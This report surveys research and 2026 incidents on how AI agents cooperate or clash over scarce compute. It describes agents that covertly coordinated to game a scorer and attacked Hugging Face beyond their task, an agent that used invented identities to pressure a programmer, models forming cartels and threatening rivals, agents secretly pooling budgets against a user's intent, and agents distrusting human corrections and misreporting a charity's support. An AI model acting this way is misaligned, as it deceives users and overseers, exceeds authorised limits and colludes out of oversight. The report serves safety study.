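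In the games for points, more capable models tended to follow the incentives more closely. They defected when a single round rewarded defection, and did better than GPT-4o when a mediator or contract rewarded cooperation. With mediation, GPT-4o reached 24 percent on *CoopEval*'s scale, while the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash reached 85 to 87 percent. If this pattern holds outside such games, capable agents will respond more strongly than weak ones both to a shortage that raises the gain from seizing a resource and to a rule that removes that gain.

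A change in training can also alter a model's behaviour without making it more capable. Anderson describes how Claude began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated vending-machine competition. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out for Opus 4.8. Developers still have to protect agents from exploitation, but Anderson warns that training them to hold firm could lead to more fights, while training them to defer to a group could make it easier for them to collude.

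## What has been seen outside controlled experiments

In June 2026, a researcher wrote in an online post that one of his coding agents had cancelled two other agents' jobs to free the chips they shared. This is the kind of clash over compute that the theory describes, but the evidence is weak because it consists of a single post without logs. According to the post, nobody had told the agents about one another, so the one that cancelled the jobs may have taken them for leftovers from earlier work and not known that it had rivals.

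Better-documented cases from 2026 mostly show AI agents helping one another, often against the wishes of the people who ran them. Several come from security tests that were not designed to study cooperation.

### Agents that pooled their findings

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It meant each agent to work alone, attacking its own program to retrieve a hidden string of text. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave one another messages on an internal service. In about five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

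This is the best documented of the cases. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment from OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They also had only six days on its premises, so they relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident.

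The agents had a strong reason to share. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most of the agents had worked out the right flag by cheating but believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. A way to fool the scorer would help all of them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues to how it worked.

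An agent can share such a trick and still use it, and each agent passed or failed on its own task, so helping a peer did not lower the helper's result. The incident is good evidence that agents will share useful information, but poor evidence of how they would divide a fixed number of chips.

The agents in effect combined their computing budgets by dividing up the work. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) recounts that when the agent that started the board ran low on budget, it passed its findings to a successor with a larger one. The successor then assigned jobs to other agents.

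### Clashes over shared equipment

Agents could copy findings freely, but one agent's use of some equipment left less of it for others. In early July, before the attack, heavy use by agents brought down the internal service they used to exchange messages. Later, one agent complained that another's programs were blocking its group's queue and that the other agent had ignored requests to pause.

The agents developed rules for such cases. An agent could post "HOLD" to ask others not to change something, or "VETO" to object to a plan. When the agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The first agent later thanked the teammate. The rules sometimes failed. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, and another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold.

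These agents knew about one another and could talk, unlike those in the June report. That may be why they made rules instead of simply cancelling each other's work, but too much else differed between the cases to be sure.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

Wijk and colleagues describe some agents that went beyond sharing and risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Several tried to crash the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If this failed, the agent could not get the original back and would almost certainly fail its task. Others left behind scripts to report on the scorer after the agents had submitted their answers and shut down.

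This goes beyond cooperation as defined so far, because the agent that gives up its run ends up worse off. But many of the volunteers had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents whose budgets were nearly used up, and some volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already seen the flag.

Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of passing. Giving up its run has a 10 percent chance of producing a discovery that raises 300 other agents' chances by one percentage point each. The agent loses 0.02 of a pass and the others together gain an average of 0.3, so the sacrifice makes sense if the agent values a peer's pass at more than a fifteenth of its own. If its chance of passing were 50 percent, it would have to value a peer's pass more than its own. A shortage of compute can therefore encourage sacrifice by leaving some agents with little chance of passing.

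One agent agreed to end its run after others urged it to, though it had a very large budget left. It reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to delay, but a peer pressed it to keep its word, and it apparently did. The agent that invented the reporting scripts removed its own script minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

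OpenAI says its scorer never checked how an agent had obtained the flag, so this work did not improve the agents' scores. An agent that sacrificed its run because it thought its flag was worthless may have given up a passing score.

The agents' motives are hard to establish. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack found that 97 wanted information about the scorer, while 21 mentioned helping peers or returning favours. The investigators did not have time to check the AI's labels closely. They saw no sign that agents tried to benefit from others' work without contributing, in contrast to the reasoning models that gave little in the public goods game.

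i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. The agents may have given in to pressure because training made them agreeable, imitated the self-sacrifice in human writing, or learned from training that rewards a group's success. OpenAI favours an explanation like the last one for the message boards themselves, which it thinks grew out of training agents to work in teams.

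### Cooperation at people's expense

The agents cooperated with one another but not with the people around them. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in, although many recognised that it was outside their task. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so.

In one case, an agent hesitated because its user had authorised an attack only on the test program. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. But some agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it thought this would manipulate a real person.

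The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a smaller case the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes an agent that left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to work with other agents on the same security challenge. The agent also explained how to reuse accounts it had left behind, and later agents did so. This is good evidence that agents pooled resources, since AISI ran the test itself, but not that they made sacrifices, because leaving the accounts behind probably took little effort. In the same series of tests, an agent invented several identities to pressure a real programmer into accepting malicious code, but the programmer refused.

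Cooperation between AI systems can leave a person worse off. Suppose a user asks two agents the same question and gives each a separate budget of chip-hours, wanting them to work independently so that a disagreement will reveal a mistake. Each agent is trying only to give the right answer. If they secretly pool their budgets, they can do one longer analysis and both submit its result.

| Chip-hours per agent | Each agent is right, budgets separate | Each agent is right, budgets pooled | User accepts a wrong answer, budgets separate | User accepts a wrong answer, budgets pooled |
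|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 90% | at most 4% | 10% |
| 20 | 90% | 92% | at most 1% | 8% |

If two agents with 10 chip-hours each pool them, both are right more often. But the user accepts a wrong answer at least two and a half times as often, because two agents that share one analysis never disagree. By the definition used so far, the agents are cooperating, even though this leaves the user worse off.

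Scarcity makes this worse, because pooling raises each agent's chance of being right by 10 percentage points when budgets are small, compared with 2 points when they are larger. If the user rejects both answers whenever pooling is discovered, the user has to discover it more than 11 percent of the time to deter it when budgets are small, but only about 2 percent of the time when they are larger. A shortage can thus lead AI systems to cooperate more with each other and less with the people they work for. The price agreements among AI sellers followed the same pattern, with customers in the user's place.

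Therefore, evidence that AI systems cooperate with each other cannot show whether they will cooperate with humans. Anderson makes the related safety point that a group of agents may lack a property that each member has, such as being easy to monitor. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal this.

### Sharing a workspace in the AI Village

The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, shows how agents that are allowed to work together behave over a longer period. It began with four agents and now has 27, which run for eight hours a day and pursue shared goals for one to three weeks at a time. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes it as a field site rather than a controlled experiment. Each agent has its own virtual computer, so the Village provides more evidence about shared records and trust than about scarcity.

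The agents often agree too readily. When they planned a scavenger hunt for human helpers, they praised one another's additions and within five minutes had expanded it into a worldwide scheme with buried time capsules and an analytics dashboard. They all wanted the project to succeed, but none of them kept it small enough to carry out.

Trust could also collapse without anyone cheating. In one game, agents secretly rolled a virtual die, and any that rolled a one had to hide a reference to an egg in the code they were all writing. An agent running on a DeepSeek model mistook GPT-5's untidy indentation for a coded message about eggs, and the group voted GPT-5 out. As in a stag hunt, the suspicion that others might defect was enough to end cooperation.

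Human corrections did not always help. The group voted out another agent after a technical failure, and stood by its decision even after an administrator confirmed the fault. On another occasion, agents spent a day searching for a document they had imagined. When humans told them it did not exist, the agents thought the humans were trying to deceive them. Kozobarich notes that the agents usually accept corrections, but may trust their shared history over a human who contradicts it.

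Agreement inside the group also misled people outside it. The charity Heifer International politely turned down a tool the agents had built for checking who qualifies for benefits. The agents recorded the reply as a sign of support and eventually told other organisations that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million people. Those organisations were misled even though the agents may not have intended to lie. The agents work from summaries of their own past, which can lose the original facts.

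These episodes are moderately well documented. Kozobarich followed the project's daily runs and quotes the agents directly, but she chose striking episodes and does not count how often similar ones happened.

### What nobody has counted

Security breaches are investigated, but when two agents take turns on a chip without trouble, there is no incident to report. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that collaboration between agents is a trend in the industry. His company hosts spaces where people can add their own agents to a group that coordinates through a shared message board. There is no public count of how many such groups work without trouble.

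Selective reporting can make clashes seem much more common than they are. Suppose agents share chips 10,000 times and clash in 10 of those cases. If people report half the clashes but only one in a thousand of the peaceful cases, there will be about 5 reports of clashes and 10 of peaceful sharing. Clashes would then make up a third of the reports but only a thousandth of the cases.

In the security tests, AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, nine of them among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These runs were not independent, since some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them joined the message board. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat,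 so those that joined were probably not typical.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and no others as serious. This suggests that such break-ins are rare. But the scan looked for signs of internet access, so it could easily miss two agents competing for chips inside a company's own network.

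The test conditions also make it hard to generalise, because OpenAI and AISI had both switched off safeguards that normally protect the public. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

No one can separate the causes of the cooperation either. About 95 percent of the agents in the OpenAI incident were copies of one model, many faced impossible tasks, and they could help one another without lowering their own scores. Training for teamwork and pressure from other agents may also have contributed. A developer could isolate some of these causes by repeating the test in a sealed network with tasks that agents can solve, or by letting only a fixed number of agents pass. With that limit, each agent that passed would leave fewer places for the others, and the developer could see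 whether the agents still shared what they found.
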